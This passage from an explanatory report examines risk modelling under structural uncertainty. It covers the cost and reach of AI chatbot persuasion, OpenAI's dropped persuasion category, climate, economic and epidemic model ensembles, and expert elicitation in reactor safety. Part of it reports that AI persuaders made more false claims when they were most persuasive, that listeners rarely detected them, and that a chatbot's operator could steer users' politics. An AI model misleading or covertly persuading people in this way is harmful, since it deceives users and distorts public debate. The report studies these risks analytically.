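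For the chatbot, they used their actual recruitment costs. Meta advertisements that offered no payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. Adding 5 cents per conversation to run the model gives $3.68 per conversation, and $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74. That figure fell to $53 with advertisements that offered $1, and to $48 with recruitment through a paid survey site.

On these figures chatbots are cheaper, but the comparison depends on an assumption that favours them. Chen and colleagues kept 1% of the survey effect for the advertisement and 100% for the chatbot. They acknowledge that the second figure may be too high. Changing only these percentages in the same formula gives very different answers:

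| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as published) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | About $340 to $530 |

The experts gave their 14% for video advertisements, so applying it to chatbots is only an illustration. People who choose to have a conversation probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start. Even so, using the median expert's answer instead of the lowest one reverses the ranking.

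The calculation also treats added support for a policy as added votes, an assumption that the word "voter" hides. The 5 points are an increase in the share of survey participants who supported a tuition policy, and someone can change their mind about tuition fees without changing which candidate they vote for.

Newer models could lower the price by being more persuasive, since doubling the effect would halve the cost. The chatbot in this experiment was about as persuasive as the human video, while the 2026 study found AI more persuasive than expert humans in conversation. Making the AI cheaper to run would hardly matter, because running the model accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68 and almost all the rest was spent on getting someone to start talking.

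The number of people chatbots could engage also limited their effect. Chen and colleagues estimated that talking to every active US user of the survey site would yield about 5,500 votes, and that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would yield at most about 57,000. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing campaign methods, but that this could change quickly as models improved and more people used them.

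### Whether more supply matters

The cost of getting attention is also central to the dispute about cheap messages. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argue that demand and distribution, not supply, limit misinformation. The internet already holds more false content than anyone could read, so producing more changes little unless more people want it or someone puts it in front of them. The argument has the same form as structure B in the counterfeiting example, with attention in place of paper and ink.

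Ben Tappin, a co-author of the three Hackenburg studies, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. Most researchers show people a message and measure how much it changes their views. The 2026 study of expert persuaders cites this essay and adds that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does. A less persuasive message seen by ten million people can therefore have more influence than a more persuasive one seen by a thousand.

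The evidence on targeting also gives the sceptics some support. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and personalisation never added more than one point in the *Science* experiments. If AI could make messages much more convincing by tailoring them to each reader, cheap production would matter even with a fixed audience. The same paper found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas in the *Science* experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. This disagreement affects the conversation pathway more than the cheap-message one.

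One answer from those who worry about AI persuasion is that AI supplies labour as well as text. Campaigns and propagandists could always write a message once and copy it, but they needed a person to conduct each two-way conversation. AI removes that need, although someone must still be willing to talk to it.

Another answer is that chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. A campaign has to pay to reach people, but the company that runs a popular chatbot could influence its existing users by deciding which positions its model will argue for. An estimate based on advertising prices would miss this influence because it doesn't depend on paid distribution.

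A third answer is that small effects can decide a close election. This is true of any campaign method, and it doesn't show that AI increases the total amount of persuasion, because campaigns might use AI to replace work that people already do.

Simon and Altay's argument therefore works well against the fear that large numbers of AI-written posts will change many minds, since those posts must compete for the same limited attention. It is weaker when the persuasion happens inside products that people already use every day.

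### Accuracy and trust

AI could also make public information worse without favouring any side. The *Science* experiments provide some evidence about the quality of what AI adds. Automated checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but claims were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. More likely, a model that produces many claims also makes more mistakes.

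Participants in the 2026 study were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

These results describe what goes into the information supply, but estimating damage also requires knowing what people would otherwise have read or heard. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and that some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. The same chatbot could improve the beliefs of someone who mostly reads propaganda and worsen those of someone who reads a good newspaper.

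None of the experiments measured trust in news or institutions across a society. Trust could fall because people encounter convincing fakes, or because constant warnings about fakes lead them to doubt real recordings. In the second case AI would do harm without deceiving anyone, and an experiment that counts changed opinions would not detect that harm.

### OpenAI's category and the 2026 elections

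OpenAI used to rate each major model for persuasion risk, and in 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium". Chen and colleagues objected that the rating relied mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive the model's messages seemed. Such judgements rarely match the messages' actual effect on opinion, so the rating could have been much too high or too low.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models for severe risks before release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

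There is a reasonable case for dropping the category if distribution is the bottleneck, because a test of persuasiveness in conversation would then reveal less about harm than watching for real campaigns. But investigators can only find campaigns that leave traces, and they would miss any gradual effect on ordinary users who ask a chatbot about politics. Dropping the category also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether new models are becoming more persuasive, as the later experiments suggest.

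OpenAI's usage rules also cover only its own products. In the *Science* experiments, researchers took a small, freely available model and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. The combination was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone can run such a system without OpenAI's permission, which weakens the case for relying on usage rules and means that tracking OpenAI's models would cover only part of the risk.

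Spending on AI-made advertising in the US elections of November 2026 shows that campaigns have adopted the tools, but not that voters saw more advertising or that the advertisements changed votes. An AI-made video may have replaced one that a film crew would have shot. Campaigns also spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing results in places with many and few AI-made advertisements would not separate the effect of the advertisements from the reasons for buying them.

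Such totals also leave out conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange text messages with the public. These exchanges are closer than videos to what the experiments tested, but a count of messages sent would not show how many people replied or whether they voted differently. Researchers have measured how ordinary campaign texts affect voters' behaviour, so they should be able to do the same for AI texts.

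## Running rival models side by side

Most of the AI assessments described so far choose one causal pathway and estimate the numbers along it. Climate scientists and epidemiologists also disagree about structure, but they often run several different models, called a model ensemble, instead of choosing one. Several groups each build their own model and run it on the same scenario, and the spread between their results shows some of the structural uncertainty.

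The spread in the models' results only partly measures the uncertainty, because it leaves out any causal structure that nobody has modeled. Researchers also have to decide whether to report the whole range, look for conclusions that hold in every model, or combine the results into one estimate.

### Averaging the counterfeiting models

Bayesian model averaging is a standard way to combine the results, and Draper argued for it in his 1995 paper on model uncertainty. Call the candidate models M₁ to Mₙ, the available data D and the quantity of interest Y. Then

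P(Y | D) = P(M₁ | D) × P(Y | M₁, D) + … + P(Mₙ | D) × P(Y | Mₙ, D)

Each model supplies its own probability distribution for Y. The analyst multiplies each distribution by the probability that the model is right, given the data, and adds up the results. These probabilities are the weights. They sum to 1, and they come from Bayes' theorem:

P(Mₖ | D) is proportional to P(Mₖ) × P(D | Mₖ)

P(Mₖ) is how plausible the analyst found the model before seeing the data. P(D | Mₖ) is how probable the data would be if the model were right, so a model loses weight if the data would be surprising under it.

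In the counterfeiting example, the ratio of successes with AI to successes without it was 2 under structure A (skill is one of several obstacles), 1 under B (only materials matter) and 6 under C (easier success also attracts more people). An analyst who gives these structures weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets an average ratio of

(0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 6) = 2.5

The average ratio of 2.5 is a sensible figure for someone who only needs to budget for average losses, but it is a poor forecast because none of the structures predicts it. The full distribution is more informative. On these assumptions, there is a 30% chance of no increase, a 50% chance of a doubling and a 20% chance of a sixfold rise.

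A bigger trial would hardly narrow this distribution. With 20,000 people in each group, the interval for structure A is already only 1.86 to 2.15. The standard deviation between the three structures is about 1.8, and even two million participants would barely change it.

The trial can't improve the weights either, because its results are equally probable under all three structures. Updating on them with Bayes' theorem leaves the weights unchanged.

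### What an average can hide

Structure C has a weight of only 0.2 but contributes 1.2 of the 2.5 average. Moving 0.1 of the weight from C to A lowers the average to 2.1, while moving 0.2 from A to C raises it to 3.3. Equal weights give 3.0. The average therefore mostly reflects the analyst's opinion, unless the analyst has good grounds for the weights.

The weights also add up to 1 across the listed models, which leaves no probability for any other model. An earlier variant of structure A, in which the AI system helps with the other steps as well as the engraving, had a ratio of 4. Giving it a weight of 0.2 and shrinking the others in proportion raises the average from 2.5 to 2.8. More data might not reveal such an omission, because the weight tends to concentrate on whichever listed model fits best, even if all of them are wrong.

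Errors are harder to notice when all the models share them. For example, structures A, B and C all ignore the possibility that banks will start using AI to detect forged notes. If banks do, all three estimates could be too high, and the spread between them would not show it. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong in different ways.

Near-copies cause a related problem by giving one structure extra weight. If two teams submit almost identical versions of structure A, the equal-weight average falls from 3.0 to (2 + 2 + 1 + 6) ÷ 4 = 2.75, even though the second version adds no new information about counterfeiting.

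### Climate models that ran too hot

All of these problems have come up in climate science. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research centres run their climate models on the same emissions scenarios. The sixth phase, CMIP6, was the main basis for the projections in the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Climate scientists call this collection of models an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whatever models the centres have, rather than a planned sample of possible model structures.

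Climate researchers used to give every model equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". *#NotAllModels* (Gavin, 2021), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, argued that this had done little harm with earlier models because their range of climate sensitivity happened to be close to what other evidence suggested. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It ranged from 2.1 to 4.6°C in those models, while other evidence made 2 to 4.5°C seem reasonable.

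The coincidence ended with CMIP6. The IPCC judged from several lines of evidence that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C and likely between 2.5 and 4°C. Gavin compared 50 models with those ranges and found 40 within the very likely range and 23 within the likely range. Eight had a sensitivity above 5°C.

Most of the hot models came from highly respected centres, including Britain's Hadley Centre, and they reproduced the present climate very well. As a group, the CMIP6 models were also better than their predecessors at simulating sea ice, rainfall and the Southern Ocean. But the hottest models were hard to reconcile with evidence about past climates, and their clouds amplified warming more than those in earlier models, especially over the Southern Ocean.

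Equal weighting would have let these models raise the projections. Under very high emissions, the middle 90% of CMIP6 models projected warming of 2.7 to 5.7°C between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues' *Future Global Climate*, the IPCC report's chapter on projections, instead gave a very likely range of 2.4 to 4.8°C. That range came from combining the models with observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity.

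Lee and colleagues attribute about half of the increase in projected warming since the previous phase to the scenarios rather than to the structure of the models. The new scenarios exert a stronger warming influence than the older ones with nominally the same emissions. Researchers comparing two ensembles therefore need to check that both ensembles used the same inputs before attributing the difference to model structure.

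For many other quantities, such as changes in atmospheric circulation, Lee and colleagues lacked the evidence to narrow the range, so they used the raw ensemble. They reported the middle 90% of model results as a "likely" range, a term the IPCC uses for a probability of at least 66%. They lowered the stated probability to allow for errors that the spread between models does not capture, and the size of this allowance is set by convention rather than calculated. Lee and colleagues say that no universal, robust method for weighting an ensemble exists and that expert judgement must be part of the assessment.

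The IPCC also included the hot models in its maps of the world after 1.5, 2 or 4°C of warming, since a model that warms too quickly can still be useful for estimating regional effects at a given level of warming. Lee and colleagues also described the consequences of warming above the very likely range. They considered such warming extremely unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Weighting by performance and independence

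A more formal alternative to equal votes is to give more weight to models that match observations and less to models that resemble each other. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, applied such a scheme to 33 CMIP6 models. The weight of a model is

e^(−(D/a)²) ÷ [1 + the sum of e^(−(S/b)²) over all other models]

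D is the model's distance from the observations, and S is its distance from another model. The constants a and b set how small these distances must be to count as close.

The numerator is larger for models that match the observations more closely. A model at distance a from the observations scores e⁻¹, or 0.37. At twice that distance it scores e⁻⁴, or 0.018, about a twentieth as much. The denominator reduces a model's weight when other models are similar to it. An exact copy has S = 0 and adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator, so each of two identical models gets half the weight it would get alone. A very different model adds almost nothing.

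Brunner and colleagues measured the models' performance on maps of temperature and air pressure for 1980 to 2014, comparing geographical patterns, year-to-year variation and the temperature trend. The trend counted for half the score because it is the best guide to future warming. They included the other measures because the trend varied about as much between runs of a single model as between different models, so a model could match the observed trend by luck.

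Lee and colleagues recount that the IPCC's previous report selected models for their ability to reproduce Arctic sea ice, and that later work found natural variability had affected the selection, so models were chosen partly by luck.

The new scheme gave the best model about four times an equal share of the weight, and each of the three worst less than a twentieth of an equal share. Four of the five lowest-ranked models were among those that project the fastest warming as carbon dioxide rises. Weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century under very high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C, and narrowed the likely range by 13%.

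Nobody can yet check these projections against the climate of 2100, so Brunner and colleagues tested the method on simulated climates. They treated each of 27 models from the previous CMIP phase in turn as the real world. They used its simulated past to weight the CMIP6 models, then compared the weighted projection with its simulated future. The median improvement over equal weighting was about 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period. In about 15% of cases, weighting made the projection worse, by up to roughly a quarter. For one of the 27, the weights lowered the projected warming, but that model warmed more than the unweighted average.

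This is a demanding test of a weighting scheme, but it can't detect an error that every model shares, because the climate model treated as reality has that error too.

The weights also depend on the question. Sanderson, in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, argues that a model's skill is its ability to project a particular change, not a fixed property of the model. Duplication also matters more for some questions than for others. According to Lee and colleagues, giving less weight to models from the previous phase that shared a component changed projected global warming by much less than 0.1°C. But it substantially changed how much the models seemed to agree about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

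Modellers may know that a model has a defect and still not know whether to give it more or less weight. Rugenstein, Dhame and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the SST Pattern Problem and the Hot Model Problem*, found that climate models that fail to reproduce short-term swings in the temperature difference between the eastern and western Pacific tend to have high climate sensitivity. They concluded that understanding this link could provide physical reasons for trusting the high-sensitivity models either more or less.

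### How much warming costs

Economists who estimate the damage from warming have a more consequential structural dispute, over whether a higher temperature lowers the level of a country's output or its rate of growth.

Suppose two models agree that a permanent rise in temperature reduces a country's output by 1% in the first year. In the first model, the rise affects the level of output, so the country stays 1% poorer than it would have been. In the second, it lowers growth, so the country loses another 1% every year. After 75 years, its output is 0.99⁷⁵ = 0.47 of what it would have been, a loss of 53%.

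In 2021, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton estimated 800 versions of the relationship between temperature and economic output and tested how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Many performed about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect, but their projections for 2100 differed widely. Models in which temperature affected the level of output centred on losses of 1% to 3%. For the best-performing models in which it affected growth, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%.

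Performance weighting works poorly here because past data barely distinguish the models. An average over all 800 would also depend on the mix of growth and level models the economists chose to include, just as duplicates of structure A affected the counterfeiting average.

In 2024, Frances Moore and colleagues collected 1,823 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the total damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They also surveyed the people who had produced such estimates about which structural features a model should have. Estimates differed partly because of whether damage persists in the model. The average published figure, leaving out extreme values, was $132 a tonne. Changing only the weight given to each model structure, to match the experts' views, more than doubled the average to $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874.

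A well-known estimate from the same year shows how one error can spread through many assessments. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz calculated in *Nature* that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income by mid-century. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the estimate into the climate scenarios it publishes for banks. Other researchers then found that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. After the three researchers corrected the data and changed their method, their estimated range of losses widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

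Banks that used those scenarios could have built very different models of their own loans and still inherited the same mistake, so agreement among their results would not have been evidence that the damage estimate was right. The retraction doesn't settle whether warming affects the level of output or its growth rate, since bad data can distort an estimate in either kind of model.

### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

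During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, case forecasts differed so much that people questioned whether the models were useful. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, asked whether the models disagreed about what to do. They rewrote 37 published models in a common framework and ran them all from the same starting point of ten infectious people in a population of 10,000.

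All 37 models divide the population into compartments, such as people who can catch the disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. The simplest models have no compartments for hospitals or funerals, although the disease can spread at both. Others add hospitals, funerals or both, which gives four structures in total.

Without any intervention, the projected number of cases ranged from 184 to 9,887. Li and colleagues then simulated five interventions. They first assumed that each changed the relevant rate by 30%, then varied the strength of one at a time while keeping the others at 30%.

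| Intervention | Models in which it came first, all at 30% | Models in which it came first when it alone was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Less transmission at funerals | 22 | 31 (at 80%) |
| Less transmission in the community | 10 | 32 (at 50%) |
| A lower death rate among patients | 3 | 26 (at 60%) |
| Less transmission in hospitals | 2 | Few, even at 100% |
| More patients in hospital | 0 | Few, even at 100% |

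When every intervention was set at 30%, reducing transmission at funerals was among the top two options in 29 models, and reducing it in the community was among the top two in 33. An official could therefore have chosen a reasonable response without knowing whether to expect hundreds of cases or thousands.

The top-ranked response still varied with the structure of the model. Reducing transmission at funerals ranked first in every model without hospital or funeral compartments, while reducing transmission in the community ranked first in six of the eight models that had both.

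Li and colleagues calculated that if officials knew which model was right before they chose an intervention, they could reduce the number of cases by 11% on average. Learning only which of the four structures was right would provide 82% of that benefit, while learning only whether the outbreak would be small or large would provide 12%. The public argument had been about the size of the outbreak, but the structure of the models mattered more for the decision.

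The ranking is less secure than one might expect from a comparison of 37 models. Some models have no funeral compartment, so Li and colleagues had to decide how to represent a reduction in funeral transmission. They acknowledge that these choices may have made the comparison less fair. The models also belong to one broad family, so they could share errors. And a 30% reduction may be much cheaper or easier to achieve for one intervention than for another. The second column of figures shows that a more effective intervention can move from third place to first, so officials also need to know what each one can achieve in practice.

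### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Li and colleagues compared models after the epidemic. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, organised its comparison during the pandemic. Its coordinators typically wrote four scenarios by combining two possibilities for each of two uncertain conditions, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how contagious a new variant would be. Several teams then used their own models to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for every scenario.

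This arrangement separates two sources of disagreement. Differences between teams within one scenario come from their models, and differences between scenarios show the effect of the stated conditions. When teams publish forecasts independently, readers often can't tell whether two teams disagree about how the disease spreads or have assumed different vaccination rates.

The Hub combined the teams' results with a linear opinion pool, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions. Bayesian model averaging uses the same formula but derives the weights from Bayes' theorem. In the counterfeiting case, a pool would keep the separate chances of ratios of 1, 2 and 6 rather than replacing them with a narrow range around 2.5.

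Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated the Hub's projections in 2023. While a scenario's assumptions held, the pooled projection was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its stated ranges contained the actual outcome about as often as they should. But the scenarios stayed close to reality for only 22 weeks on average, until new variants of the virus overturned key assumptions. No weighting of the teams could have corrected for a variant missing from the scenarios they all received. This is completeness uncertainty, and the Hub responded by writing new scenarios and starting another round.

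### What AI risk modellers have tried

SaferAI built one cyber model for each of nine kinds of attack, so the nine are not an ensemble of rival models. An analyst who wanted total damage could add the estimates for invoice fraud and ransomware, because they describe different losses. If there were rival models of ransomware, the analyst would have to compare or average their estimates, because they would describe the same losses.

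*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that its ranges for annual damage widened in almost every scenario as the assumed AI system became more capable, and that all four factors contributed about equally to those ranges. We don't know how much further the ranges would widen with a second or third causal structure.

The paper suggests that many experts could build their own models to prevent anchoring, where an expert who reviews a finished model is drawn towards its numbers. The experts would then have to reach a consensus. Building separate models would reduce the influence of the organisers' first draft, but a final report that gave only the consensus would omit the spread of estimates that makes an ensemble useful.

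Independent teams would probably make different modeling choices, judging by the difficulties SaferAI describes. In one scenario, criminals send deceptive emails to thousands of people to steal and sell login details. SaferAI gave the first two steps, researching targets and preparing tools, a 100% chance of success because the attack can't happen without them. AI could improve the quality of this preparation, but since the probability can't rise above 100%, the experts have to record the improvement as a higher chance of success at a later step. Another team could include quality as a separate variable that affects every later step, and might get a different estimate from the same evidence.

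A rival model could also represent rare, catastrophic attacks separately. SaferAI asked for a range around the average damage per attack, but acknowledged that a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected harm and that people find such extremes hard to estimate intuitively.

The September 2026 paper on the workshop of 22 experts comes closest to recommending an ensemble. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among participants that the field should expect to need several models. One reason is that different decisions call for different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear around that threshold, whereas someone choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately represents how each safeguard works. The other reason is structural uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which assumptions a model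 should be built on. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in the estimates should rise. If they don't, the gap helps identify which assumptions matter most.

Modellers have not agreed on which kind of model to use. A fault tree works backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from a starting event. SaferAI and the Berkeley group both favour Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on which kind of model suits which risk, and that comparing results from different kinds is also a problem. Li and colleagues had to rewrite all 37 Ebola models to compare them fairly, even though the models belonged to the same family.

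Adding detail does not always improve a model. Five variables form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten variables form 45. Some workshop participants doubted that the data could support very detailed models. Several simple models with different structures might then be more useful than one elaborate model, although Jackson and colleagues do not test this.

They also suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more than agreement on amounts, as in the Ebola study. Two models could give very different estimates of annual damage and still put the same safeguard first. But this depends on what the models disagree about. The counterfeiting structures give the following results for two possible safeguards, one that halves a forger's chance of getting paper and ink and one that stops the AI system from helping with engraving:

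| Structure | Successes a year with no safeguard | With paper and ink harder to get | With no AI help for engraving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Controlling materials and restricting the AI system are equally good safeguards under model A. Controlling materials is better under B, and restricting the AI system is better under C. The rankings differ because the models disagree about what limits the forgers, and each safeguard acts on a different limit. Models that disagree only about the size of a threat can easily agree on the response. Disputes over biological misuse are also about what limits the people attempting it, so rival biological models might not rank safeguards in the same order.

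Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of building models from shared parts, such as a standard list of attack steps. This would save work and make results easier to compare. But climate scientists have to correct for components that their models share, and AI modellers would have to do the same.

The expert effort required is also an obstacle. SaferAI's human experts gave about 900 answers for a single scenario, so three rival diagrams with no questions in common could require about 2,700. Workshop participants already considered risk modelling under-resourced and doubted that it could keep up with new risks.

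If researchers built such an ensemble, they would still need to decide how much weight to give each model. Jackson and colleagues point to Bayesian model averaging, which has produced well-calibrated forecasts in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. Weather forecasters can check yesterday's prediction against today's weather and adjust the weights. Climate modellers have decades of observations, but Lee and colleagues still relied partly on judgement. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic AI misuse has no comparable record of outcomes, and they list methods for combining models among the priorities for research. For now, the weights would have to come mostly from experts.

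## Using expert judgement to weigh rival explanations

Reactor safety analysts have relied on experts for such weights since the 1970s, because severe accidents are too rare to estimate them from accident records. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975, was the first large attempt to quantify the danger from US nuclear power plants. It examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, tracing the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimating a probability for each step. It concluded that reactors added very little to the risks the public already faced.

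Reviewers rated the study's method more highly than its numbers. In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error ranges were much too narrow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the findings and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

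### Panels on disputed physics

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and was complete by the end of 1990. NRC staff and contractors set up seven panels, each with three to ten experts from industry, government and universities, to address the questions that mattered most to the risk and had no widely accepted answer. According to an NRC record of its work, one panel had six of these questions, including how much hydrogen a melting core would generate and how the bottom of the reactor vessel would fail.

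Trainers first had the experts practise estimating probabilities on almanac questions with known answers, because people tend to be overconfident. The experts then heard presentations of the evidence, spent one to four months on their own analyses, and met to discuss their methods but not their estimates, because people can drift towards a group's view without noticing. Interviewers then questioned the experts, nearly always one at a time. The staff averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, a simple rule that had done best in many comparisons.

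Experts with different theories could each contribute a distribution, so the average included some of the structural uncertainty that a single model leaves out. But a reader can't tell how much of the total uncertainty is structural, because the NRC staff made no consistent effort to separate the effects of structural and parameter uncertainty.

This kind of calculation can also make ignorance look like an estimate. At the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, analysts worried that molten fuel would break through the reactor vessel, fall into a pool of water and explode there. In NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the study, the chance that this would breach the inner containment wall is the product of three numbers:

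- The chance of an explosion was 0.86, because 86% of medium-sized experiments had produced one.
- The chance that the explosion would knock down the structure supporting the reactor could be almost anything, so the analysts spread it evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of that distribution is 0.5.
- The chance that the collapse would breach the wall was 0.17, the average of two experts' estimates.

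The result is 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.07. A reader who sees only the 7% would not know that the 0.86 comes from experiments and the 0.5 is almost a pure guess.

### Could a steam explosion break the containment?

The longest dispute was about an explosion inside the reactor vessel. If a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can melt and collect on a crust of refrozen material. If the crust gives way, a large mass of molten fuel falls into the water left at the bottom of the vessel. The water may then boil within milliseconds, in what is called a steam explosion. This could drive a slug of water and fuel upwards, tear off the top of the vessel and throw it through the containment, the building designed to keep radioactive material in. The last two barriers would then be breached almost simultaneously. According to a later NRC review, WASH-1400 put the chance of this at 1 in 100 for each core melt,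 with a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

Simple physics could not rule out the explosion. The fuel in a typical reactor of this kind holds up to about 100,000 megajoules of heat, while breaking either the vessel or the containment takes about 1,000. Experiments could not settle the question either, because they typically used less than 40 pounds of melt, and a reactor could hold 280,000 pounds, about 7,000 times as much.

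In 1984 the NRC convened a Steam Explosion Review Group of 13 specialists. Most of them broke the accident into a sequence of events and gave each a probability. *Evaluation of the bases for estimating alpha-mode failure probabilities*, a conference paper on the same question, notes that most analyses assumed every stage was necessary, as structure A does in the counterfeiting example. NRC staff compiled the range of answers for each stage:

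| Stage | What the experts disagreed about | Probabilities given |
|---|---|---|
| Molten fuel falls into the water all at once | Whether it drips down gradually or a crust breaks suddenly | Low for some experts, 0.75 to 1 for others |
| Much of the fuel mixes with the water | Whether steam drives the water away first | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Something triggers an explosion | Little, if the pressure in the reactor is low | 1 |
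| The top of the vessel flies off hard enough to break the containment | How much energy reaches it | 0.01 to 1 for most |

Even excluding the experts who expected the fuel to drip, multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.75 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.000075, and multiplying the highest gives 0.3, which is 4,000 times as large.

For NUREG-1150, the NRC added a 14th expert to the review group, the lead author of a study the group had reviewed, and asked the members to check and revise distributions based on their earlier findings. Twelve experts gave probabilities, two of them jointly, making 11 sets. The highest median in any set was about 1 in 100, and two experts gave a probability of zero. Weighting the sets equally gave a combined median of about 4 in 100,000. The experts did not share an account of the physics, but they all thought this kind of failure was unlikely.

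Experts could agree that a reactor's containment would probably hold but disagree about the physics, because containment fails only if every step in a chain occurs. One expert might expect the fuel to drip, while another might expect steam to push the water away. If engineers altered the reactor so that fuel and water mixed more easily, the second expert would have to raise their estimate of the risk, while the first would have much less reason to. Forecasts of AI misuse involve this kind of change, because an AI system makes some steps easier and leaves others alone. Experts who agree about today's risk may therefore disagree about how much AI adds to it.

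The median also doesn't show how much a few experts contribute to the mean. If one of 11 equally weighted experts puts the frequency at 1 in 100, that expert adds 0.01 ÷ 11, or about 0.0009, to the mean, which is more than 20 times the combined median. At the Surry plant, this supposedly negligible accident accounted for about half of the mean chance of early containment failure after core damage, though that chance was still below 1%.

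### Theofanous's causal links

A group led by Theo Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tried to make the reasoning easier to inspect. In *An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure. Part I* (Theofanous, Najafi and Rumble, 1987), they connected physical quantities instead of giving each event a probability. The size of the opening through which the fuel pours limits how much fuel mixes with water. That amount affects the energy of the explosion, which affects how hard the top of the vessel hits the containment. The group drew a band of plausible values for such links, with lines at the 5% and 95% limits, and a computer combined the bands.

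A specialist in boiling could now challenge one band without having an opinion on the strength of concrete. Theofanous expected such challenges to improve the estimate in stages, as specialists refined the links they understood best. The Steam Explosion Review Group discussed the work at three meetings, and the published report includes the reviewers' comments and his replies.

The group concluded that steam explosions did not significantly threaten containment. It gave a probability of 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,700, that more than one core melt in 10,000 would break the containment this way.

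Berman (1988), in *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure"*, rejected this conclusion. Berman, who had led an earlier study of the question at Sandia National Laboratories, held that without experiments at a relevant scale there was no technical basis for any range narrower than 0 to 1. Theofanous's own curves showed that, near the breaking point of the containment, raising the energy of the flying vessel head by about 7% increased the frequency of failure a million times, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. Raising it by 46% made failure certain. A small mistake in an early link could therefore overturn the result.

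The study also assumed a single explosion. Several experts had pointed out that a small first explosion might mix fuel and water and set up a larger one, and small experiments had produced multiple explosions. Because the chain left out this pathway, reviewers could not correct for it by checking the bands, however carefully they did so.

Corradini, vice-chairman of the review group, accepted that parts of the work were a significant advance but worried about how people would use it. In another letter with the same title, Corradini (1988) called the final probability a "quantitative opinion" that readers would tend to take as a technical fact. Breaking a problem into links lets specialists review it only if each link gets a specialist, and Corradini described one that did not. When Theofanous and colleagues removed the assumption that the bottom of the vessel would burst first and release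 pressure, the probability of containment failure rose a hundredfold. The result therefore depended heavily on the structural calculations behind that assumption, but the reviewers had concentrated on the explosion, and none of them was qualified to assess the structural work critically.

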